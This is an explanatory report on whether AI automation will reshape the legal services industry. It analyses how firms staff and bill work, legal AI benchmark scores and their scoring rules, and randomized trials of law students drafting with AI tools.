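# Whether AI automation of legal work will reshape the legal services industry, and how to judge the evidence

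## How legal work is produced, staffed and priced

The legal services industry sells advice, documents and representation to people and organisations that have deals to make, rights to protect or disputes to settle. Much of the work is reading and writing, and language models (AI systems trained on text that answer questions and draft documents) can now do a good deal of both. Many people expect this to change how lawyers practise, whom law firms hire and what clients pay. But one of these could change without the others. For example, a tool that drafts a contract in a minute could change how lawyers practise without changing whom firms hire or what clients pay. How widely such a tool affects the industry depends on who buys legal work, who does it and how the supplier charges.

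### Buyers and suppliers

Businesses are the largest buyers of legal services. In April–June 2025, US law offices took in $67.8 billion from businesses, $32.8 billion from households and $5.5 billion from governments, or roughly 64, 31 and 5 percent of the total. These figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5411*, *Revenue from Households for 5411* and *Revenue from Governments for 5411* (5411 is the industry code for legal services). The series cover only offices subject to federal income tax, which leaves out non-profit legal aid. They also exclude the salaries of in-house lawyers at companies and public agencies.

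The United States had 1.37 million active lawyers in 2025, according to the ABA Journal's *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020* (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* counts only 864,800 lawyer jobs in 2024, probably because many people keep a licence without practising. About half of those jobs are in legal services firms, 19 percent are in government, and 12 percent are held by self-employed lawyers.

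Most law firms are small. The State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* reports that 21 percent of the state's lawyers practise alone and 37 percent work in firms, and that 42 percent of those in firms are in firms of two to ten lawyers. The 100 US firms with the highest revenue, which the magazine The American Lawyer ranks each year as the Am Law 100, had 128,868 lawyers at the end of 2025, according to the legal news site LawFuel. That is less than a tenth of the country's active lawyers. The firms' combined revenue was $178.95 billion, or $1.39 million per lawyer, according to the recruiter BCG Attorney Search.

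Most of the detailed financial data come from large firms. Thomson Reuters, which sells research and AI products to lawyers, based its *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) on 184 firms: 50 from the Am Law 100, 58 from the next hundred and 76 "midsize" firms ranked below those. The report does not cover small practices, such as a two-lawyer office that handles divorces. Findings about "the industry" in such reports mostly describe firms that serve companies.

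Companies also employ their own lawyers. These in-house lawyers handle everyday contracts and decide which work to send to outside providers. Their departments are small. Major, Lindsey & Africa's *2026 ACC Law Department Benchmarking Report* (2026), a survey of more than 500 departments, found three lawyers per $1 billion of company revenue. Law firms received 93 percent of the money those departments spent on outside providers.

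Some of the rest goes to legal process outsourcers, which do routine work such as contract review at lower cost than law firms. Thomson Reuters' *Alternative Legal Services Providers 2025* (2025) estimates that the market was worth $28.5 billion in 2023, but that figure includes consultants, temporary lawyers and some software. About 35 percent of its law firm respondents said their firms use independent providers to deliver work to clients, sometimes without telling the client, so a company may pay a law firm for work that an outsourcer did.

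Some people go to court without a lawyer, which US courts call appearing "pro se". They have few options between hiring a lawyer and representing themselves, because rules against the unauthorised practice of law stop non-lawyers from giving legal advice. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that these rules may also limit what AI tools can offer the public.

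### A dispute, from instruction to invoice

Suppose a manufacturer believes that a supplier has broken a contract. Its in-house lawyer calls a partner, one of the owners of a law firm. The partner judges whether the claim is worth bringing, agrees the terms of the engagement and picks a team of associates and paralegals. Associates are lawyers the firm employs who are not partners, and paralegals organise files, do research and prepare documents for the lawyers.

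The best public breakdown of what happens next is old. In 2012 Hannaford-Agor and Waters (2013), in *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation*, asked experienced US trial lawyers how many hours each kind of staff spends on a typical case. The National Center for State Courts' *Hours Expended by Attorneys, Paralegals and Expert Witnesses to Complete Litigation Tasks* (2013) gives these medians for one side of a contract dispute:

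| Stage | Senior lawyer | Junior lawyer | Paralegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Discovery | 27.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Settlement | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Pretrial motions | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Trial | 62.5 | 47.5 | 32.5 |
| After judgment | 10 | 12.5 | 5 |
| Total hours | 140 | 145 | 81.5 |
| Hourly rate (2012) | $290 | $185 | $100 |

To start a lawsuit, lawyers interview the client, investigate the facts, research the law and draft the complaint. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer written questions, and lawyers question witnesses under oath. Lawyers can also file pretrial motions asking the judge to exclude evidence or decide the case without a trial. In firms with several lawyers, senior lawyers mostly supervise while juniors and paralegals prepare the case. The senior lawyers then take over for settlement talks and the trial.

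Multiplying hours by rates gives fees of $75,575, and two expert witnesses add $15,000. Most litigants would rather stop earlier. If this case settled right after discovery, fees would be about $29,200 based on the same medians, and junior lawyers would have worked more hours than anyone else.

These cost estimates are rough, and the division of labour they show is more useful than the amounts. Only 88 lawyers answered for contract cases, and just 3 percent of the survey's respondents worked in firms of more than 100 lawyers. Even experienced lawyers found a "typical" case hard to picture. A dispute between two large corporations can cost many times as much as the survey's estimates.

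At the end of each month or stage of the work, the firm puts everyone's recorded hours on a draft invoice. The partner may strike out time that looks excessive, such as an associate's slow first attempt at a brief. The client's in-house team may then dispute some of the remaining charges, and the firm collects the rest.

### An acquisition

In a corporate deal, a senior partner usually assembles and leads the team, as Above the Law's *10 Things to Know About Corporate M&A Practice* (2017) describes, and brings in colleagues who specialise in areas such as tax, employment and antitrust. The buyer's lawyers begin with due diligence, reading the target company's contracts and records for liabilities and risks. Junior associates do much of this reading and summarise what they find.

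Meanwhile the team drafts the purchase agreement, which sets the price and conditions and contains "representations and warranties", the seller's statements of fact about the business. If one proves false, the buyer may have a claim. The team revises the draft to address problems found in due diligence, and the two sides negotiate over who bears each risk.

Hotshot's *Private M&A Deal*, a mock deal for training associates, shows how work is divided between junior and midlevel associates when a private equity firm buys an agricultural technology company. Junior associates review contracts, revise a confidentiality agreement and prepare the disclosure schedule, which lists exceptions to the seller's statements. Midlevel associates revise the purchase agreement after searches for debts and lawsuits, and fit an insurance policy into the agreement's terms on compensation.

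The juniors' work becomes administrative as the deal nears closing, the point at which ownership changes hands. The University of Texas School of Law's student guide, *Mergers & Acquisitions*, says juniors can expect to draft officers' certificates and board resolutions, manage the online document room and keep the list of open issues. The partner and senior associates usually handle the hard negotiations and advise the board. The client is billed as in the dispute, unless it has agreed to a fixed fee.

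### The pyramid and the revenue identity

In both matters, a few expensive people direct a larger number of cheaper ones, an arrangement lawyers call the pyramid. Its usual measure is leverage, the number of associates and other fee-earning staff per partner. A firm with 20 partners and 80 such staff has a leverage of four. The firm charges clients more for an associate's hours than the associate costs, and the partners share the difference.

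Associates must produce enough to justify their pay and advance, or leave, according to Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins in *From up or out to up and out* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026). Some now stay without becoming owners, either as permanent counsel or as "non-equity" partners, who have the title of partner but no ownership share. LawFuel reports that the number of non-equity partners in the Am Law 100 grew by nearly 7 percent in 2025, compared with 2 percent for equity partners.

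The American Bar Association's Rule 5.4 prevents non-lawyers from owning law firms, so a conventional firm cannot sell shares to pay for new technology. Its partners bear the cost and decide what to do with any savings.

A firm's income from hourly work follows an identity:

**revenue = billable hours × worked rate × realization**

Billable hours are the hours recorded for charging to clients, and industry reports call their total "demand". The worked rate is the hourly price agreed with the client, after any discount from the firm's list price. Realization is the share of the value of those hours that the firm collects; Thomson Reuters put it at 90.3 percent for 2025. Take a firm that records 100,000 hours at $500 and collects 90 percent:

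100,000 × $500 × 0.90 = $45 million

Now suppose that AI saves 10,000 of those hours. If the saved hours were as collectable as the rest, revenue falls to $40.5 million, and the firm would have to raise its rate to about $556 to make up the loss. If they were exactly the hours nobody paid for, such as time on slow drafts that the partner struck from the bill, realization rises to 100 percent and clients still pay $45 million (90,000 × $500 × 1.00).

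The average hourly rate also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on who does the work and can rise while the total bill falls. In the contract dispute above, the average across all staff is $206 an hour. If the junior lawyers' hours were cut in half, fees would fall by 18 percent and the average would rise to $211, even though nobody had raised their rate.

About 90 percent of what companies spend on outside lawyers goes through standard hourly arrangements, according to Thomson Reuters. Under these arrangements, a firm that saves time bills less. By contrast, a firm that charges a fixed fee of $50,000 and halves the hours keeps the whole saving until a competitor or the client forces the fee down. Lawyers who work for a share of the client's winnings, as many do in injury cases, also gain from saving time.

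### Three kinds of tool

General chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write replies to what a user types or uploads. They draw on their training and the material supplied, and some can also search the web. Anyone can use them, including a company's in-house lawyer or a tenant with an eviction notice.

Some legal AI products search a collection of cases, statutes or the firm's own documents before answering. They pass the most relevant extracts to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. A lawyer can open and check each citation, but the search may still miss the case that matters, and the answer may misstate a case that the search found.

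A legal AI agent works through a whole assignment in many steps, using files and software tools. For due diligence, it might open the document room, read every contract, note which ones the other party could end if the company changed hands, build a table and draft the report. The DeepFlow Research project simulates an acquisition this way, with separate agents for reading documents, building schedules and managing the closing checklist. The people on its team include a lead partner, a senior associate and various specialists, but no junior associate. The simulation's designers chose these roles, so the absence of a junior associate isn't evidence of how firms staff deals.

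The categories overlap, because a general model can run an agent and an agent can search a legal database. Whichever tool is used, someone has to check the output before anyone relies on it, and the time and money this takes is the verification cost. An agent that returns a 60-page report in ten minutes may save a week of reading, or it may shift part of that work to the person who checks the report.

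### Six claims in one

"AI will reshape the legal industry" can mean any of the following:

1. AI automates legal tasks.
2. Lawyers spend fewer hours on each matter.
3. Firms hire fewer junior lawyers.
4. Prices fall.
5. Work moves between suppliers, for example from law firms to in-house departments.
6. More people get legal help.

The list reads like a chain of causes, but every link can break.

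Automating legal tasks does not necessarily reduce the hours spent on a matter. Curl and colleagues distinguish the inputs of legal work (talent, hours, tools) from its outputs (contracts, motions, briefs) and from the outcomes clients want, such as a settled dispute or a closed deal. AI makes outputs cheaper, but in a lawsuit the value of a brief depends partly on the other side's brief, so both sides may write more. Federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge who knows that reviewing each document has become cheap may allow broader requests, which could add to the work. The argument is weaker for work without an opponent, such as estate planning.

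If hours per matter fall, hiring need not fall too, because a firm staffs for its total workload. If hours per matter fall by 20 percent and the number of matters rises by 25 percent, total hours stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A firm may also keep hiring because it needs future partners.

If firms hire fewer juniors, the payroll saving goes first to the partners. The share of a cost reduction that reaches clients as lower prices is known as pass-through, and it can range from none to all. Competition normally raises pass-through, but it has less effect in legal work because clients often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the lawyer did a good job. They tend to choose by reputation, and a cheaper rival has trouble proving that it is as good.

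If prices fall everywhere at once, no supplier gains an advantage over another and work stays where it is. Work can also move because law firms' prices have not fallen. A company that finds its outside firm too expensive may buy an AI tool and review its own contracts. The law firm then loses revenue and the company saves money, but the change does not provide a lawyer to anyone who lacked one.

A change late in the list may also have a cause other than AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, companies spent less on outside lawyers and relied more on in-house ones, and law firms cut staff and changed their pricing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A drop in junior hiring today could likewise come from a weak economy, and a study that attributes it to AI has to rule that out.

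## What AI systems can do on legal tasks

The claim that AI automates legal tasks is the easiest of the six to test. Researchers give a model a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers, called a benchmark, and count how many it gets right. The best models now do well on short questions and get just over half of hard research questions completely right. They usually miss something on long assignments, and how much that matters depends on how one scores a nearly right draft.

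### Short questions

LegalBench, which Neel Guha and colleagues released in 2023, tests small pieces of legal reasoning. In one task, the model must decide whether a described piece of evidence is hearsay. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, publishes models' scores on the benchmark in *LegalBench* (2026). As of October 2026, Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.6 percent, and the next two models are within 0.3 points.

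Claude Fable 5 takes about nine seconds per question. But each question comes with the facts that matter already selected, and finding the relevant facts was much of the work in the dispute and the acquisition described earlier.

### Legal research

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. Fifteen practising US lawyers, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed 413 research questions, each of which took about four hours. In one, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt without honouring its warranty, and the haulage company stops paying. The question is whether it may stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects.

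An agent has up to three hours to search the web and a database of court decisions and write an answer. Another language model then marks the answer against the criteria, nine on average, that the lawyers considered necessary for a correct answer. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and its citations pass a check. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks with a passing answer. On the trailer question, Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but failed because it missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited nothing, so it also failed.

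To test whether a language model can mark legal work, three lawyers and GPT-5.4, the model chosen as judge, scored the same 341 criteria. The model agreed with the majority of the lawyers 87.4 percent of the time, while the lawyers' average agreement was 83.4 percent. The model therefore seems about as reliable as a human marker, although the test covered only 15 questions.

In the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an all-pass rate of 42.9 percent. It scored 8.7 percent without its search tools, so most of its success came from finding and reading the law rather than remembering it. Scores have risen since, and on 5 November Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the scoreboard for 208 of the questions, with 55.8 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from February, scored 20.7 percent on the same questions.

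Performance varies a lot by field. Models on the leaderboard average 49 percent in health law and 16 percent in family law, though the family law figure comes from only 22 questions. If the pattern holds, these tools will help a hospital's lawyers sooner than someone going through a divorce. Models also do worse when they must reconcile several conflicting authorities. In the paper, they passed 20 percent of those questions and 30 percent of the others.

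Good answers can still take a long time to use. The lawyers' model answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320. Much of the extra length was background that the question didn't call for, but a lawyer relying on the answer has to read it anyway.

### Invented citations

A language model can cite a case that does not exist. The best-known figures for legal products come from a study by Varun Magesh and others, first released in 2024 and cited by Drozdov and colleagues, in which commercial legal AI tools "hallucinated" on 17 to 33 percent of queries. The study counted invented cases, wrong statements of law, and real cases that did not support the point. General chat models did far worse in other early work. The legal products have changed since then, so the 17 to 33 percent range is weak evidence of how often a lawyer would meet these errors today.

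The source check in *Legal Research Bench* gives a newer but indirect measure of invented cases, from models released between February and June 2026. In 4.3 percent of runs, the answer met every criterion and failed only the source check, usually because a web address was invalid or did not lead to the authority named. Another 27.2 percent passed outright, so about one in seven otherwise correct answers (4.3 ÷ 31.5) had a source problem. The share with invented cases is probably lower, since a broken link may belong to a real case, but it could be higher among wrong answers.

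The number of court cases about AI-invented citations does not give an error rate. It leaves out inventions that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The number can rise even as the tools improve, because more people use them or because opponents have started checking citations.

### Complete assignments

The most ambitious test comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms and was recently valued at $11 billion. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. Each task is modeled on how a partner assigns work to an associate, with an instruction of about 50 words, a folder of client files and a document to produce.

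In one task, a buyer wants to acquire a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. The partner asks which of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control provisions, which give the other party rights if the company's owner changes. The folder holds eight important contracts and other documents, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. The agent has to work out which files are relevant and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The memo must go through the provisions contract by contract, rate the severity of each risk and recommend how to deal with it.

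This memo has 57 marking criteria, covering nine legal issues that the designers planted in the files. Some criteria are simple, such as stating that one licence stops being exclusive after a takeover. Others require work across the whole folder, such as adding up the total financial exposure or reconciling contracts that define "change of control" differently.

Vals AI runs the test on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, with internet access switched off. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade each piece of work separately. Each model passes a task only if the work meets every criterion, and the final score is the average of their pass rates.

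### Counting criteria or counting tasks

On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) with an all-pass rate of 27.1 percent, which is 65 passes out of a possible 240 (two judges, 120 tasks). Its criteria pass rate, the share of individual criteria that its work met, was 96.3 percent. Depending on which rate they quote, people can say of the same documents that AI usually fails or that it does nearly all of an associate's assignment.

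The gap is mostly arithmetic. Harvey's first release had about 75,000 criteria for 1,250 tasks, or 60 per task. If a model has a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each criterion, and its errors are independent of one another, its chance of meeting all 60 is

0.963^60 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent. Gemini 4 Argon did much better than that, probably because errors cluster. A draft that overlooks one contract fails every criterion about that contract, while another draft has no errors at all. In *Legal Research Bench*, too, the same questions tended to defeat one model after another.

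Differences in the number of criteria per task could also explain much of the gap. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and the other half had 100, the average would still be 60, but a model with independent errors would now pass about 25 percent of tasks, because the short ones are much easier to get completely right.

With 60 criteria per task, a model that misses 3.7 percent of them misses about 2.2 per task. Since 27 percent of the drafts meet every criterion, the rest miss about three each on average.

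Grupen and colleagues count a draft with three gaps as a failure. They argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is incomplete rather than 80 percent useful, because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal or come to light only after closing. This is a good argument about a report that goes straight to the client.

But a partner normally corrects an associate's draft before it goes to the client, and Harvey's own instructions are to produce work that is ready for review. Geng and Liu (2026) ran agents on the public version of the benchmark. They conclude in *Parthenon Law* that such agents are already useful even though they rarely complete a task, because the lawyer can review a draft instead of writing one.

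Whether that saves time depends on how hard the gaps are to find. The partner knows that a draft probably has a few, but not where. Geng and Liu sorted the errors that GPT-5.5 made when it worked in Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose agent software. Missing facts and wrong or missing numbers and dates made up about 40 percent of the failed criteria, misapplied legal rules about 10 percent, and problems with the form of the document about 8 percent. The partner can easily check a date against the contract, but may have to reread the files to find a missing fact, which is work the agent was supposed to save.

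The all-pass rule also treats every miss alike, so a formatting mistake can fail a task just as a missed risk does. *Legal Research Bench* weights its criteria, which gives some idea of how serious the misses are. In about 41 percent of failures, the answer missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points, such as the central legal conclusion. The other failures missed only less heavily weighted points, although many of those points called for a particular statute or controlling case.

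Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Thomson Reuters (2026), introducing its own benchmark, CoCoBench, argues that yes-or-no criteria can hide bad work. For example, a draft may cite a real authority that does not support the point, and a marker who checks only whether the citation is there will pass it.

Whichever score one prefers, almost all the cost of using a model's draft is the cost of checking it. Gemini 4 Argon took 29 minutes and cost $10.55 per task. That amount would buy about three and a half minutes of a junior lawyer's time at $185 an hour, the rate in the 2012 survey of trial lawyers.

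### Why the rankings disagree

With only 120 tasks, chance has a large effect on the order. The standard error of the leader's score is

√(0.271 × 0.729 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.04

or about four percentage points. The next four models scored 25.0, 25.0, 23.8 and 23.3 percent, so the board cannot show which of the five is best. A larger test helps less than one might expect. Drozdov and colleagues had 413 questions and 13 models, and only two of the 12 neighbouring pairs in their ranking differed by a statistically significant amount.

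Performance also depends on the software around the model, called the harness, which supplies its tools and instructions and controls what happens when it fills its context window or stops early. Geng and Liu gave GPT-5.5 the same 1,251 tasks in two harnesses. Its all-pass rate was 3.8 percent in Codex and 11.0 percent once they added their own system, which includes checklists and automatic checks on dates, numbers and citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only from 11.8 to 12.0 percent.

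Geng and Liu built the system that won, which is a reason for some caution. They also gave it a library of 1,251 written procedures, the same as the number of tasks in the benchmark. They removed details of individual tasks from these procedures, but the gain could still be smaller on work they had never seen.

Several organisations have published scores for Harvey's benchmark. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports Harvey's own first scores. In *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the independent testing company Artificial Analysis presents a version it rebuilt with its own harness.

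| Scores from | Date (2026) | Judges | Best model | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues | 26 May | Models from several families | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| Artificial Analysis | 7 July | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% |
| Vals AI | 19 November | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% |

The scores in the last column rose fourfold in six months, partly because models improved, but the test also changed. Artificial Analysis left out Harvey's tools for producing Word and PowerPoint files and required the agent to use the exact file name specified. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy and replaced a document that did not match its task. Under all-pass scoring, one impossible criterion makes a task impossible to pass. If those 17 criteria were in 17 different tasks, a perfect agent could not have scored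 above 86 percent on the old version.

Scores from a single board are better evidence of progress. On the November board, GPT-6 Astra passed 7.1 percent of tasks and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 16.3 percent. But being newer or having a strong record elsewhere doesn't guarantee a model a high score. Claude Fable 5.2 passed only 5.0 percent of tasks on the same board, although its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had come within half a point of the lead in legal research.

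Agents also do worse when they have more to search. Half the tasks in Harvey's public set have seven source documents or fewer, while a law firm's archive may hold millions. Harvey's *Legal Agent Bench Law Firm Knowledge* tests whether agents can find precedents and client preferences in a firm's past work. Two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, met only about half its criteria.

### Who makes the tests

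Most of the organisations behind these benchmarks have a commercial interest in them. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) points out that Harvey sells legal AI and that its team chose what counts as good legal work. Harvey gave partial credit in an earlier benchmark, BigLaw Bench, and reported that its own models produced 74 percent of a lawyer-quality work product. In 2026 it scored other companies' models on the stricter all-pass rule, and none reached 10 percent. There are good reasons for the stricter rule, but low scores for general models also benefit Harvey, which sells a specialised product.

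Thomson Reuters, which criticises yes-or-no marking, sells a competing assistant called CoCounsel. Vals AI offers licences to 200 of the *Legal Research Bench* questions. The company Mercor runs another scoreboard for Harvey's benchmark in partnership with Harvey. The top score on that scoreboard, *Harvey LAB*, is 27.4 percent. Academic-looking work can also have commercial ties. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, disclose that their employer, micro1, publishes three of the legal benchmarks they cite.

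None of this shows that any score is wrong. Anyone can download Harvey's public tasks and judge whether the criteria are sensible. The private tasks are harder to check, so readers have to trust that they resemble the public ones. There is a good reason to keep them private, because developers could train their models on published tasks.

### Comparisons with lawyers

Nobody appears to have published a score for human lawyers on Harvey's benchmark, so we can't tell whether 27.1 percent is better or worse than an associate would do. It could well be better. An associate with a 98 percent chance of meeting each of a task's 60 criteria, independently of the others, would pass only about 30 percent of tasks, and 98 percent is a high standard for a first draft.

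It is hard to compare AI systems fairly with associates. The law firm Allens decided against including a real associate in its 2024 test of language models on Australian law for that reason. Researchers making such a comparison would have to decide how much time the associates get, whether they may ask the partner questions and how much they should already know about the field. They would also have to prevent the markers from guessing which drafts came from a machine.

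Vals AI compared AI tools with lawyers twice in 2025. The first study, in February, covered seven tasks, including summarising documents, answering questions about them and marking up contracts. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the lawyers came from Cognia Law, an alternative legal services provider. Harvey entered its AI tool in six of the tasks, and the tool matched or beat the lawyers on five, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). It scored 94.8 percent on answering questions about documents and matched the lawyers' 80.2 percent on building a chronology of events.

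The second study, in October 2025, tested ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and the specialised tools equalled or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the study did not include the biggest sellers of legal research tools.

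These results show that by 2025 AI tools could match some lawyers on short, well-defined tasks, and the models have improved since. The results are weaker evidence about the profession as a whole. In the February study, vendors chose which tasks to enter, so they could avoid those their tools did badly. The lawyers came from a single provider, and specialists in a large firm might have done better. A 2024 experiment that compared AI with lawyers on contract review has similar problems. Both Vals studies also compared a tool working alone with a lawyer working alone, but in most firms a lawyer uses the tool and checks its output. Measuring how well lawyers perform with AI requires trials in which some lawyers use it and others don't.

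## How AI changes the speed and quality of lawyers' work

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people by chance to do a task with or without an AI tool, then compare the groups' work and how long it took. Because assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck probably comes from the tool and not from more capable people choosing to use it. The time measured includes checking and correcting the tool's draft, which a benchmark leaves out.

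In the two main trials, law students using AI finished most tasks 12 to 37 percent faster. Their work also improved with the newer tools, but it did not become reliably more accurate. Nobody appears to have measured savings of that size across a practising lawyer's whole week.

### GPT-4 on four tasks

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first trial in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They enrolled 60 students from the University of Minnesota Law School, replaced most of the 22 who dropped out, and ended with 59. Each student watched about two hours of training videos on using GPT-4 for legal work and did some short exercises.

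The students then drafted four documents:

- a complaint to be filed in federal court
- a two-page contract between a homeowner and a house painter
- a one-page section of an employee handbook on breaks for pumping breast milk
- a memo advising a client whether a product needs an allergen warning

Only the handbook section required legal research. For the complaint, the students received the elements of each claim, and for the memo they received the four cases to read.

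Half the students used GPT-4 for the complaint and the contract, and the other half used it for the handbook and the memo. Students tracked their own time, and each earned $300 however long they took. The researchers told them to imagine a client who watches fees, and to stop once they would be comfortable giving the work to a supervising lawyer. One of the researchers used a rubric to grade each task, without knowing which student had written it or whether they had used GPT-4.

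| Task | Grade without GPT-4 (out of 4.0) | Grade with GPT-4 | Minutes without | Minutes with | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 | 32% |
| Handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 | 12% |

All four time savings are statistically significant, but the change in grade is significant only for the contract, where it is about two-thirds of the step from a B to a B+. The estimates are imprecise because the groups were small. For the memo, the 95 percent confidence interval for time saved runs from 5 to 53 minutes.

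The total average time for the four tasks falls from 512 minutes to 415, or 19 percent. The simple average of the four percentage reductions is higher, at 22 percent, because the longest task had the smallest reduction. To estimate how many hours AI will save, a firm therefore needs to know how its lawyers divide their time between tasks.

On the complaint and the contract, GPT-4 improved the weakest students' work the most. A student who had scored one grade point higher than another on a different task scored about 0.66 points higher on the complaint without GPT-4, but only 0.16 points higher with it. The handbook and the memo, where GPT-4 barely changed the grades, did not show this pattern. Fast and slow students saved similar amounts of time. AI may even harm strong students' work. In a 2026 trial described in University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, some strong students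 made good memos worse by revising them with AI.

The ranking of the tasks is less certain than the average saving because the same group of students had GPT-4 for both the complaint and the contract, where the gains were largest. If that group was slightly faster and better than the other, the results would overstate GPT-4's effect on those two tasks and understate it on the handbook and the memo. Choi and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in grade average or year of study, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

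### Two newer tools on six tasks

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise in October 2024 with 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, and tested two tools. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early "reasoning model", which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI, made by the legal research company vLex, searches legal sources and gives the model ready-made instructions, so users have less to write.

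Each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI. According to the trial's registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the average of the five scores measured overall quality. The students reported how many minutes they spent. The researchers had planned for 153 participants. They registered the trial in December, after it had ended, which protects less against choosing measures to suit the results than registering in advance.

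Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the tasks on which each tool improved overall quality:

| Task | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a client | No clear gain | Better |
| Legal memo for a partner | Better | Better |
| Analysis of a complaint | Better | Better |
| Motion to consolidate | Better | Better |
| Letter about a non-compete agreement | Better | No clear gain |
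| Non-disclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain |

Where the tools helped, quality rose by 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and by 8 to 15 percent with Vincent AI, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). On five of the six tasks, o1-preview cut the time by 12 to 28 percent and Vincent AI by 14 to 37 percent. The non-disclosure agreement was the only transactional task, so the trial provides little evidence about the quality of deal work. Choi and colleagues had found their largest gain on a contract, but it was a simple one with the terms supplied.

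Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Students who used o1-preview also produced better legal analysis on three tasks. Neither tool made the work consistently more accurate, and on one task the students who used Vincent AI were less accurate than those without AI. The exception was the complaint analysis, where everything the students needed was in one document and o1-preview improved accuracy. A partner therefore gets a draft that reads better but needs as much checking as before, and the better writing may make mistakes harder to spot.

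The graders also counted invented material, such as made-up facts, and found 11 instances in work done with o1-preview, three with Vincent AI and four without AI. Each condition covered about 250 pieces of work (127 students × 2 tasks), so invention was rare in all three. The numbers are too small to be sure that o1-preview made it more common. If students were equally likely to hand in an invention with o1-preview and without AI, the 15 instances would still split 11 to 4 or more unevenly about 12 percent of the time. In the GPT-4 trial, each piece of work received a single grade, so a low grade could reflect either an invented case or a badly organised argument.

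### What a doubling of productivity means

The most quoted results of the 2025 trial are its productivity gains: 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and about 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI, on five of the six tasks. A reader could easily take a 100 percent gain to mean that the work took half the hours. But the registry entry defines productivity as

**productivity = overall quality ÷ minutes spent**

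Suppose a student without AI writes a memo that scores 4 and takes 100 minutes, which is 0.04 points per minute. With AI, the memo scores 5 and takes 62.5 minutes, which is 0.08 points per minute. Productivity doubles, but the time falls by only 37.5 percent because part of the gain is in quality. A firm that bills by the hour would bill 37.5 percent fewer hours for a better memo.

Even so, the average changes in quality and time can't produce a gain of 140 percent. If o1-preview's largest quality gain and its largest time saving had both come on the same task, productivity would have risen by

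1.28 ÷ 0.72 − 1 ≈ 0.78

or 78 percent. The likely explanation is that the researchers calculated productivity for each piece of work and then averaged the results, which gives a lot of weight to people who finish very quickly. Take two students who each need 100 minutes without AI. With AI one needs 40 minutes and the other still needs 100, and all the work scores 4. Their total time falls by 30 percent. Their productivity scores are now 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07, a gain of 75 percent.

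The measure also treats quality and speed as interchangeable. A memo that scores 2 after ten minutes counts as twice as productive as one that scores 6 after an hour (0.2 against 0.1 points per minute), though a partner might have to rewrite the quick one from scratch. The percentages also depend on the marking scale. A rise from 4 to 5 on a 1-to-7 scale is 25 percent, but the same improvement on a 0-to-6 scale would be from 3 to 4, or 33 percent.

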